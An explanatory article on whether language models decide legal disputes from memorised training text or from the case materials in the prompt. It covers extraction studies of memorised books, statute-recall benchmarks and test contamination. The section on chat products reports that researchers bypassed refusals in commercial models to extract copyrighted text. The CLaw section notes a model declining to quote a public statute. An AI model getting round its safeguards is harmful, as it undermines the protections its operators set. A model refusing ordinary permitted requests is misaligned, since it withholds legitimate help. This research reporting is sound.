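# Do language models decide legal cases from memory or from the materials they are given?

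## What does it mean to decide a case from memory or from the materials supplied?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If a user gives it the papers of a lawsuit and asks for a decision, it will produce one, usually with reasons. The decision can draw on the case materials, which are the facts, evidence, briefs, statutes and precedents the user included in the prompt (the text the model receives). It can also draw on what the model retained from its training, which for most large models includes a great deal of law.

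The source of the answer matters to lawyers because a court has to decide on the law and on evidence that the parties could contest. It also matters to researchers, who often test models on cases that real courts have already decided. A model that has memorized how a case ended can score well without working anything out.

### Weights and prompt

A model's memory sits in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, the main stage of training, as learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Current training sets run to trillions of tokens. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. After training, a judgment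 remains in the model only through its effect on the weights, which can range from a slight shift in how the model writes about leases to the ability to reproduce whole passages.

The weights normally don't change while someone uses the model. The model uses the weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After a few thousand repetitions, it has written a judgment. Nothing in this procedure marks a word as remembered or as taken from the prompt, and the same weights that hold remembered law also let the model parse a statute the user has pasted in. If the product includes a search tool, the documents it finds are added to the prompt, so they also count as case materials.

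Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, surveys her group's work on these two sources, which researchers call "parametric" (held in the model's weights) and "contextual" (held in the prompt). She concludes that researchers still have a poor understanding of how and when models use or ignore supplied text.

### Judgments in the training data, papers in the prompt

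Court decisions are attractive training text because they are plentiful, carefully written and mostly free of copyright. In the decade before 2024, librarians at Harvard Law School scanned tens of thousands of law reports to create the Caselaw Access Project, which covers almost all precedential law in the United States. The Library Innovation Lab's *Transitions for the Caselaw Access Project* (2024) gives the total as six million cases, while Harvard Magazine's *Making the Public Record Public* (2024), which reported the full public release in March 2024, gives it as seven million. Kandpal and colleagues put 40 million pages from the project into the Common Pile, an open training set, along with 900,000 cases from CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. Harvard's scans cover volumes published up to 2018. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's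 Case Law*, announced that the nonprofit is now digitising the volumes published since then.

Public access to court rulings differs in other countries. Court rulings make up more than half of the text in *MultiLegalPile* (2023), a 689-gigabyte multilingual legal training corpus. Its compilers attribute this to good public access, especially in common law countries. By contrast, *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) contains over 250,000 cases from the United Kingdom but is available only for research and under restrictions.

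Open training sets show what text a developer can easily obtain, but not what a particular commercial model was trained on, because the large developers don't disclose their data. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) point this out for GPT-4 in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. Still, a well-known American appellate decision was very probably in the training data, perhaps many times. A published opinion typically contains the facts, the rule and the result, so a model trained on it was given the question and the answer together.

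Experiments rarely give a model as much material as a court has. In a US federal appeal, Rule 10 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure defines the record as the original papers and exhibits from the trial court, the transcript if there is one, and a certified copy of the docket entries. The court also has the parties' briefs and the statutes and precedents they cite. Many experiments supply a paragraph of facts and a rule, some supply only a question, and some vary the amount. For example, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares the performance of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on 30 recent European Court of Human Rights cases with and without relevant context in the prompt.

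### Four things a model can remember

"Memory" in a legal setting covers at least four things.

A model may have memorised the text of a judgment well enough to continue the opinion from its opening sentence. It may have learned the outcome of the case, for example that the tenant won, from a news report, even if its training data did not include the judgment. It may have learned the legal rule, which textbooks, law firm websites and hundreds of other opinions repeat. It may also have learned the usual result on similar facts, such as that tenants tend to win disputes over deposits, without relying on any particular case.

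The four do not always occur together. A model might recite a famous passage and still name the wrong winner. The fourth is the hardest to exclude from a test, because no search for copied text will find it. Kapoor and colleagues call memorisation a spectrum because even a model that never saw the exact problem has seen similar ones, and can then answer with much shallower reasoning than the problem seems to require.

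Some developers deliberately train models to memorise the law. The training of *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal models, includes a task that rewards matching the official wording of statutes and penalises free paraphrase, and a separate task for mapping facts onto legal norms. The developers treat exact recall as a prerequisite for sound reasoning because they think an error in the statute's text affects all the reasoning that follows.

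### What a judge may bring to a case

Human judges also bring knowledge of the law to a case, and they are free to use it. The official notes to Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs when a court may accept a fact without proof, quote the evidence scholar Edmund Morgan, who wrote that a judge determining domestic law is "unrestricted in his investigation and conclusion". The judge may reject both parties' accounts of the law and look for a better one.

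Facts about the parties are another matter. The notes call them adjudicative facts, the who did what, where, when and with what intent. The usual way to establish them is evidence, which the other side can rebut and cross-examine. A court may skip proof only where a fact is not subject to reasonable dispute, because everyone in the area knows it or because an unimpeachable source settles it, and even then a party who asks is entitled to be heard. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 2.9*, part of its model code for judges, a judge may not investigate the facts independently. The association's ethics committee has applied that ban to online searches, as the ABA Journal reported in *May judges search the internet for facts?*

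Besides the law and the parties' facts, deciding a case requires ordinary background knowledge. The notes use an example from the administrative law scholar Kenneth Davis. When a witness in an accident case mentions a "car", the judge and jury assume that it was an automobile and not a railway carriage, that it moved under its own power, and that it probably had four wheels. Every case involves hundreds or thousands of such facts, so it would make no sense to require a model to decide from the prompt alone.

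These rules treat the four kinds of memory differently. A model may recall the legal rule, as any competent judge does, provided that the rule is current and comes from the right jurisdiction. It may recall a judgment's text to use as precedent, but not to supply facts about the present parties that nobody put in evidence. The outcome of the case before the court does not yet exist in a live dispute, so remembering it matters mainly in tests on old cases, where it gives the model the answer. Memory of how similar cases usually end is proper only for some purposes. A judge may draw on experience to weigh testimony, and a consistent line of precedents is itself law, but the fact that landlords often lose does not prove that this landlord paid late.

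### Dependence as a question about changes

Knowing something and relying on it are different. A model may be able to recite an entire judgment and still work out its answer from the statute in the prompt. What matters for a decision is dependence, and the cleanest way to define it is by intervention. Write the answer as a function of the two sources:

A = f(W, P)

A model's answer depends on part of the prompt if changing that part, with the weights and the rest of the prompt held fixed, changes the answer. It depends on something in the weights if changing that, with the prompt held fixed, changes the answer. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so in practice the effect is a change in the probability of an answer. If a model finds for the tenant in 90 runs out of 100 with one version of the prompt and in 15 out of 100 with another, the change in wording made a difference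 of 75 percentage points.

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false statements, such as that grass is purple, and varied only how firmly the prompt asserted them. Qwen2.5-7B's answer followed the false statement 90 per cent of the time when the prompt presented it as definite, and 14 per cent when it was presented as an unverified rumour. The weights and the claim were the same in both conditions, so the framing caused the difference.

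Changing the weights is harder. Every answer depends on them, since a model with scrambled weights writes gibberish. The more useful question is whether the answer would differ if the model had gone through the same training without this judgment, or with a different rule as the common one. Retraining a large model to find out is very expensive. Researchers cannot simply remove the memory either, because nobody knows of a place in the network that holds it and nothing else. Augenstein's group found that they could remove most of the neurons in the layers they examined without much change in the model's predictions, although earlier work had assumed that those layers held most of the knowledge. Researchers therefore mostly work with the prompt. They look for cases in which the remembered answer and the supplied answer differ, and check which one the model gives.

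Such a test also needs to check that the model has the relevant memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models with prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" When asked who wrote a book, some small models almost never gave the true answer if the prompt stated a false one. But those models also got none of these questions right without the false statement, so they had no memory of the answer to set aside in favor of the prompt.

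*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a rival definition based on the content of the answer. It counts whatever follows from the prompt as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric. This is convenient for scoring long answers, but it cannot establish where a verdict came from. If the prompt and the model's memory both support a verdict for the tenant, that verdict counts as contextual even if the model would have given it without the materials.

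### A deposit returned on day 25

Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord returns the deposit 25 days later. The statute in the prompt allows 21 days, but the most common rule in the training data allows 30, and the model answers 30 when asked without the statute. The model will find that the landlord was late if it applies the statute in the prompt, and on time if it applies the rule from memory.

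The answer is yes under the supplied statute, because 25 is more than 21, but no under the remembered rule. The model's answer is therefore evidence about which of the two it used.

If the landlord instead pays on day 35, the payment is late under both rules. A model that applied the statute and a model that ignored it would both correctly find for the tenant, so the test can't show which source a model used. The two rules disagree only for payments from day 22 to day 30. If a researcher chose payment dates at random from the first hundred days, about 91% of the cases would have the same outcome under both rules.

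Even for day 25, an answer of "late" is not conclusive by itself. The model may have applied the statute, or it may have picked up a general tendency to side with tenants and ignored the dates. To distinguish these, the researcher changes the statute in the prompt to 30 days and leaves everything else the same.

| What the model does | Paid day 25, statute allows 21 | Paid day 25, statute allows 30 | Paid day 35, statute allows 21 |
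|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the supplied statute | Late | On time | Late |
| Applies the remembered 30-day rule | On time | On time | Late |
| Always sides with the tenant | Late | Late | Late |

Only the model that applies the statute changes its answer between the first two columns. If a single change to the statute has no effect, that is weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the statute, because a different change might have an effect. In the day-35 version, raising the statutory period from 21 days to 30 leaves every answer at "late", but raising it to 60 would lead a model that applied the statute to answer "on time".

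A single answer may not show which rule a model used. A model that answers "on time" in the first column may have recalled the 30-day rule, or it may have compared 25 with 21 incorrectly. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that rephrasing the question, with the model and the conflicting statement unchanged, could shift the share of remembered answers by tens of percentage points. A sound test therefore repeats each version in several phrasings and compares how often the model gives each answer.

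A model can also combine memory and reasoning in a single answer. If it correctly finds the landlord late on day 25, it takes the 21 days and the 25 days from the prompt, but it takes from its weights what a deposit is, how to compare two numbers, and perhaps that a missed deadline has consequences. Or it may half remember the real case, lean towards the tenant from the start, and then find an argument in the statute for that result. The contributions of memory and the prompt need not add up to 100%. All of these routes can produce a correct answer, but changing the inputs and observing how the answer responds can distinguish them.

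### Where each source enters a legal decision

Lawyers divide a decision into steps, and the balance between memory and materials differs from step to step. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 test tasks for language models, builds on a scheme common among American lawyers: issue, rule, application, conclusion. It adds two categories, the interpretation of legal texts and the understanding of legal argument. In its example, the issue before a federal court is where a company has its principal place of business if it sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The rule, from the Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that the principal place of business is where senior officers direct the company. Application connects the rule to the fact that the chief executive and the board work in California, which leads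 to the conclusion that the principal place of business is California.

In the deposit case, the issue is whether the landlord returned the deposit in time. The facts in the prompt raise this issue, though a model trained on many such disputes will identify it faster. The rule can come from the prompt or from the model's weights. The model can read the 21-day deadline from the statute if the prompt includes it. Otherwise it has to recall a deadline from its weights, and the most common one may belong to another state; Guha and colleagues stress that rules differ between jurisdictions. To apply the rule, the model needs the payment date, which has to come from the prompt, and knowledge of what counts as returning a deposit, which comes mostly from the weights. The conclusion should follow from these steps, but the model can bypass them by relying on a remembered outcome or a sense of who usually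 wins.

LegalBench is designed to test some of these separately. Its rule-recall tasks don't supply the rule, so a model can answer only from its weights. In one, the model must list the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court. Its conclusion tasks supply a rule, and the model must give the outcome. The prompt for one states that the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a body of American commercial law, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law governs real estate and services. The model must then say which applies when Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. For the application step, graders check that the model's explanation has no errors and contains an inference, such as that a bike is a movable good.

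These are reasonable measures of whether a model can reach the right result when given the rule. They are weaker evidence that the model used the rule it was given, because the rule in the bike prompt is the real one, and any textbook on American contract law teaches it. The bike question is like the payment on day 35 in this respect. If the prompt instead said that the UCC governed services and the common law governed goods, memory and the prompt would give different answers.

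## How much of their training text can language models reproduce?

A model can decide a case from memory only if its weights store information about the case or the law. The most direct way to check is extraction, in which a researcher gives the model the start of a passage from its training data and compares the model's continuation with the original. Much of the recent research uses books, because authors are suing developers for copying them, but the method works the same way for judgments and statutes.

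### From single tokens to whole passages

In the standard test, the researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, puts the first 50 (about 38 English words) in the prompt and keeps the other 50 as the target. The model continues the text by choosing the most probable token at each step, and the passage counts as reproduced if the continuation matches the target exactly.

This gives a yes or no from a single continuation. In ordinary use a model picks its tokens partly at random, so a passage that fails to appear on one run may turn up on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured how probable the target was. They multiplied the probabilities of its tokens:

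p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the model's probability for the first target token given the prompt, p₂ is its probability for the second given the prompt and the first target token, and so on. Running the original passage through the model once gives the probability of every token in it, so the researcher doesn't have to generate any text. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the study used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

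The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Suppose the prompt contains the opening lines of a judgment, and the model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each token has a probability of 99%, the passage has a probability of about 60%.

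A passage with a low probability can still appear if someone asks often enough. Each run misses it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the passage whose tokens each have a 90% probability, the chance p of an exact copy in one run is 0.00515. The chance of at least one exact copy in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99485¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. A 95% chance requires 580 runs.

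| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 100 runs | At least once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 55% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 60.5% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This requires the 50 tokens to have an average probability of about 87% (a geometric mean, since the probabilities multiply). Three tokens at 10% each would lower the passage's probability to 0.1% even if the other 47 were at 100%. A passage exactly at the threshold appears on average once in a thousand runs, but there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in any given thousand.

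A high probability could also mean that the text is easy to guess. To check, the researchers ran the same procedure on Llama models with four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. In one of the novels, no passage reached a probability of even a ten-trillionth of one per cent. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model assigned high probabilities to four small areas of the book, which contained widely copied quotations such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

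Judgments contain a lot of standard wording. Thousands of opinions state the standard for summary judgment in nearly the same words, so a model that completes such a paragraph has memorised the wording but may never have seen that particular judgment. An extraction test on case law should therefore use passages specific to the case, such as its facts.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

The main experiment covered 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, tested the 100 tokens that followed, and calculated the book's "coverage", the share of its text that lay inside at least one extractable target.

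For most models and most books, coverage was close to zero, but in some cases it was very high. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage was still 43% when only targets with a probability of at least 50% counted. The same model had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, although that book was also in its training data. Across randomly chosen passages from Books3, the model's extraction rate was only about 0.6%, but this average doesn't show how much memorisation varied between books.

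Coverage of the same book also varied between models. At a threshold of 1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, although all three had Books3 in their training data. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but about 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. A researcher who knows that a text was in the training data, or how large a model is, therefore still can't tell how much of that text the model can reproduce.

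The researchers also tested whether a model could reproduce a whole book, which tests on short passages can't establish. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and the chapter headings, and had it continue from its own output using a search method that follows several likely continuations at once. The model produced nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, and the model would not reproduce most of the books they tested this way.

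In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues found that extraction rises with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. The book study's results mostly fit these findings, but at a threshold of 50%, the small Pythia model had slightly higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B. Longer prompts made a large difference for some books. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

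Prompt length matters for legal use because case materials often run to thousands of tokens. If they include several pages of a published opinion, a model may reproduce the rest of it from memory, even if a short quotation would not have led it to do so.

### Models behind a chat interface

Lawyers mostly use commercial products, which developers train to hold a conversation and often to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used 13 books, two of them out of copyright, mostly choosing titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of the book and then repeatedly asked it to continue.

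The companies don't expose the probabilities needed for the formula above, so the researchers compared the output with the book. They looked for matching stretches of text, joined those separated by only a few words, and discarded any with fewer than 100 matching words. Their main measure is the number of matching words that remain, in the right order, divided by the length of the book.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get these results from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, or of a July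 2025 novel that the researchers included as a control.

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between products and each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, after producing about 3,200 words of near-exact text. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the later chapters may be in its weights as well. They found that the same request could be refused at one time and succeed at another.

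A model can fail the extraction test and still remember what happens in a text. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* because it produced no matching stretch long enough to count. Yet it wrote a scene with the same characters, the same pale figures coming out of the trees and the same fight, in different words. The researchers saw similar overlap with every model, though they looked at this only informally. Extraction would likewise miss a model's knowledge of how a case ended if the model couldn't recite the opinion.

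### Near-exact copies

A missing space around a dash is enough to fail an exact-match test, and many texts circulate in several editions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The probability of extraction is the sum of the probabilities of all these continuations.

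Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14% to the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 15% and 7%, bringing the total to 36%. The model would have failed the standard yes-or-no test on this passage because the exact text was not its most likely continuation.

There are too many near-exact versions of a passage to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, and almost all of them are nonsense with next to no probability. Random sampling is slow too. By the formula for repeated runs, if a near-exact copy has a probability of 1%, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing one, and a reliable estimate at the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000. The new method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at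 each step, extends them, and adds up the probabilities of the final versions that are close enough to the original. It can miss some versions, so the total is a minimum, which was 72% for the *Gatsby* passage.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The standard test extracted 0.61% of them. Counting exact copies by their probability raised the figure to 1.42%, and including near-exact copies raised it to 2.57%. The rates stayed close to zero on passages written after the model's training cutoff.

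For *The Great Gatsby*, the larger model had more passages that counted as memorised only when near-exact copies were included. Llama 2 7B had 76 such passages, and Llama 2 70B had 1,606. For 80% of those 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because the researchers limited the model to its 40 most likely tokens at each step. Older figures based on exact matches therefore understate memorisation, especially for large models.

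Allowing five edits is reasonable when testing whether a model has memorised a passage, but five is too many when quoting the law. A single edit can be enough to change "21 days" to "30 days" in a statute or to delete "not", so a near-exact copy may still state the wrong rule.

### Statutes and judgments

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early and influential study of what models recall about American cases, Dahl and colleagues asked models factual questions about federal decisions, such as who had written the opinion. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They also did better on well-known cases than on obscure ones. We would expect this from Carlini's finding about repetition, because later opinions, textbooks and news reports all repeat a leading Supreme Court case, while a routine district court ruling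 may appear online only once. The models in the study are now several generations old, so its error rates are out of date, but the reason for the pattern still applies.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent and more detailed test on statutes in *CLAW*. They collected all 306 Chinese national statutes, including every available historical version, and divided them into 64,849 entries, down to subparagraphs. They tested ten general-purpose models from early 2025 or before. In one task, the model received a citation, such as the name and date of a law and an article number, and had to recite the text. In the other, it received the text and had to name the article, paragraph and subparagraph.

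Doubao-1.5-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, named the correct article most often, but only 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 56%, and Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth at 24%. When the answer also had to include the correct paragraph, the models' average accuracy fell to about a third of what it was for the article alone.

The models also had difficulty reciting the text. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, Doubao scored 0.451, the next best model 0.253 and GPT-4o 0.018. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models were trained on more Chinese law, and perhaps on more repetitions of the same text.

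The errors would mislead a lawyer because most of the recited text is genuine. When asked for Article 45 of the Advertising Law, which requires venue and platform operators to stop illegal advertisements, DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct text but then added the penalties from Article 64 as though they were part of Article 45. When reciting the Patent Law, it replaced a reference to "procedures" and "time limits" with the vaguer "specific measures". In other answers it gave a superseded version of the law, invented a provision, or declined to quote a public statute.

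CLaw measures something different from the book studies because a citation is a much weaker cue than the first 50 tokens of a provision. A model that fails to recite Article 45 from its number might complete it correctly from its opening words. CLaw also counts refusals as failures. Its scores are therefore likely to understate what the weights contain, though they are a fair guide to what users get when they ask for a provision by citation, as lawyers do.

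The same paper roughly compares reciting law with applying it. The researchers gave the models the facts of 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had selected as guidance for other courts, asked each model to resolve the main dispute, and had another language model grade the answers against the court's reasoning. Models that located statutes more accurately tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.70. But Doubao, by far the best at reciting, came seventh of the ten, while GPT-4.1, among the three worst on most measures of recitation, came fourth. The correlation may exist only because better models are better at both tasks, and ten models are too few to tell. Still, the exceptions show that recitation can't be used as a substitute measure of legal ability.

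These results also count against a strong claim in Mik's *Caveat Lector* (2024), a warning to lawyers about language models, that the models' knowledge of law is limited to strings of words memorised in their weights. If that were so, the models that recite statutes worst should also do worst on cases that depend on those statutes. GPT-4.1's results suggest that it retained something usable about Chinese law without the exact wording. Mik's advice to verify every sentence is sound whether a model paraphrases the law or misquotes it.

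### Memorised text and memorised habits

Extraction can't detect whether a model has a habit of answering a familiar kind of problem the same way even when the details change, such as always finding for tenants. Researchers look for such habits by altering a familiar problem slightly and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

Logic puzzles suit this kind of test because a computer can generate new ones and check the answers. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie et al., 2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". Ann must be the knight and Ben the knave, because if Ann were lying, Ben would be a knight who had told a lie. If Ben instead says "We are of different kinds", the answer is reversed, because if Ann were the knight, Ben would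 be a knave telling the truth. A model that had memorised the original solution would get the new puzzle wrong.

After the researchers trained models further on such puzzles, the models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but often failed on slightly altered versions, a sign of memorisation. The same training also made them better at puzzles they had never seen. Memorisation and reasoning grew together, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. A model that has memorised a thousand negligence judgments may have learned from them how to analyse negligence, but it may still give the old result when someone changes a decisive fact in one of them.

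Board games allow a similar test, with rules in place of facts. In a 2026 study of atomic chess, a variant in which every capture also destroys nearby pieces, language models played worse once the game departed from familiar rules. This fits the idea that part of their skill is habit tied to the usual game. The drop in performance is not conclusive, because people also play worse under new rules until they have practised. Stronger evidence would be models choosing moves that are good under the old rules but bad under the new ones.

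### What extraction cannot establish

Successfully extracting a text from a model shows that the weights hold it, but not that the model used it to reach a particular answer. An extraction prompt gives the model the opening of a passage to continue, while a prompt for a legal decision contains facts, arguments and a question.

Models also memorise unevenly, even within a single book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but little of one stretch of about 45,000 characters, however long the prompt was. A model may likewise have memorised an opinion's famous paragraphs, which other courts quote, but not the order at the end. Giving a model only a case's citation and asking it to choose the holding is a more direct test of whether it has memorised what the court decided than asking it to reproduce the opinion.

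A text may have been in the training data even when extraction fails. Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, yet less than 0.4% of the book could be extracted at any threshold from 1% upwards. Extraction can also fail because of the test itself, as with the short prompts for *Beloved* and the refusals from GPT-4.1. A researcher who can't extract a judgment therefore can't assume that the case is new to the model.

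Extracting a passage from a model does not show which document the model learned it from. Phi 4 could complete quotations that appear in Coates's book without any training on the book, because the same words are widely available online. A passage from a Supreme Court opinion could have entered a model's training data through the official report, a casebook or a newspaper. For the few models with public training data, researchers can search that data for the passage and list the documents that contain it.

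## Were the legal test questions in the training data, and do later cases give a cleaner test?

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it for a test question. Researchers can instead look for signs that a model recognises the question, or test the model on cases that no court had decided when its training ended.

Contamination raises a test score without any gain in ability. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and works out a share a of the others correctly. Its score is

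m + (1 − m)a

If m is 40% and a is 60%, the model scores 76%. Anyone who relies on that score will expect the model to get 76% of new cases right, when the true figure is 60%.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. This led to speculation that AI would soon replace lawyers. Kapoor and colleagues objected that GPT-4 might have seen the questions in training.

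Their evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and the model could solve most Codeforces problems from before that date but not the later ones. They concluded that it had memorised the older solutions, at least in part. This makes it plausible that contamination affected the bar exam result, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's own Codeforces test used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very poorly on it.

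In their view, a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff strongly implies contamination, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Developers often keep training a model after the main stage, and newer exam questions can enter the data then, for instance when a user types them into ChatGPT.

Kapoor and colleagues also objected that the bar exam gives a lot of weight to knowledge of legal subjects, which language models are best at, and little to the practical skills lawyers need. This objection would apply even if GPT-4 had never seen the questions.

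### A quiz on the original wording

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) looked for contamination in SARA, a set of 376 short problems in US tax law that has been public since 2020. In 276 of them, the model must decide whether a statement follows from the statute and the facts, and in the other 100 it must calculate the tax owed.

The researchers adapted an existing quiz in which a model has to pick out the exact wording of a problem from among paraphrases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the paraphrases by replacing a few ordinary words with synonyms. Names, dates, amounts, section numbers and legal terms had to stay the same. For example, the versions of a problem about Alice's tax exemption say that either no "other" or no "additional" taxpayer can claim a deduction for her, and that her exemption is either "equal" or "equivalent" to $0. Knowing tax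 law doesn't help a model choose between these versions.

In the first round, options A to D are all paraphrases, and the correct answer is E, "None of the provided options". This round tests which letters the model tends to choose when the original isn't there. With five options, random guessing would pick each letter 20% of the time. If a model picks a letter less often than that, the researchers call it a non-preferred position.

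In the second round, the original wording replaces one of the paraphrases, always in a non-preferred position. If the model now picks that letter often, a habit of choosing it can't be the explanation. The researchers repeat this round for every non-preferred position and correct each result for the model's remaining tendency to choose that letter:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o, the observed agreement, is the share of second-round questions in which the model picks the original. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share of first-round questions in which it picks the same letter even though the original is missing.

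Suppose a model chose B in 10% of the first-round questions, and chose it in 50% of the second-round questions, when B was the original. Then

κ = (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.40/0.90 = 0.44

A κ of 0 means the model picked the letter no more often than before, and a κ of 1 means it picked the original every time. If a model recognises a share κ of the problems and follows its old habit on the rest, it will pick the original in a share κ + (1 − κ)p_e of all the problems. In the example, this gives 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10, or 50%, the observed figure.

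The table shows, as percentages, the lowest and highest κ that Kordjamshidi and colleagues found for nine models. It also shows the models' accuracy on SARA when they answered directly from the statutes in the prompt.

| Model | Lowest κ | Highest κ | Statements judged correctly | Tax amounts exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
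| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 67.1% | 73.0% | 89.7% | 72.9% |
| o4-mini | 56.6% | 64.0% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 57.0% | 93.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 44.0% | 89.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 37.0% | 85.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 29.0% | 83.5% | 10.4% |

They also ran the quiz on o3 (62.4% to 68%), Claude Opus 4 (60.2% to 63%) and o3-mini (34.4% to 41%).

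Models with higher contamination tend to do better on the tax problems. Using the lowest κ for each of the nine models, the correlation is about 0.70 for the statements and 0.76 for the tax amounts. But newer models are generally more capable and more likely to have SARA in their training data, so the correlation would exist even if memorisation had no effect on the scores. GPT-5.1 is one exception, as it calculated the most tax amounts correctly with a much lower κ than either Gemini model. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause, so they also tested the models on altered tax rules and cases.

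The κ values are probably less exact than they look. GPT-5.2 scored 67.1% to 73% at medium reasoning effort but 63.7% to 67% at low effort. The effort setting normally changes how long a model works on a question without changing its weights, so the difference probably comes from how the model worked through the quiz.

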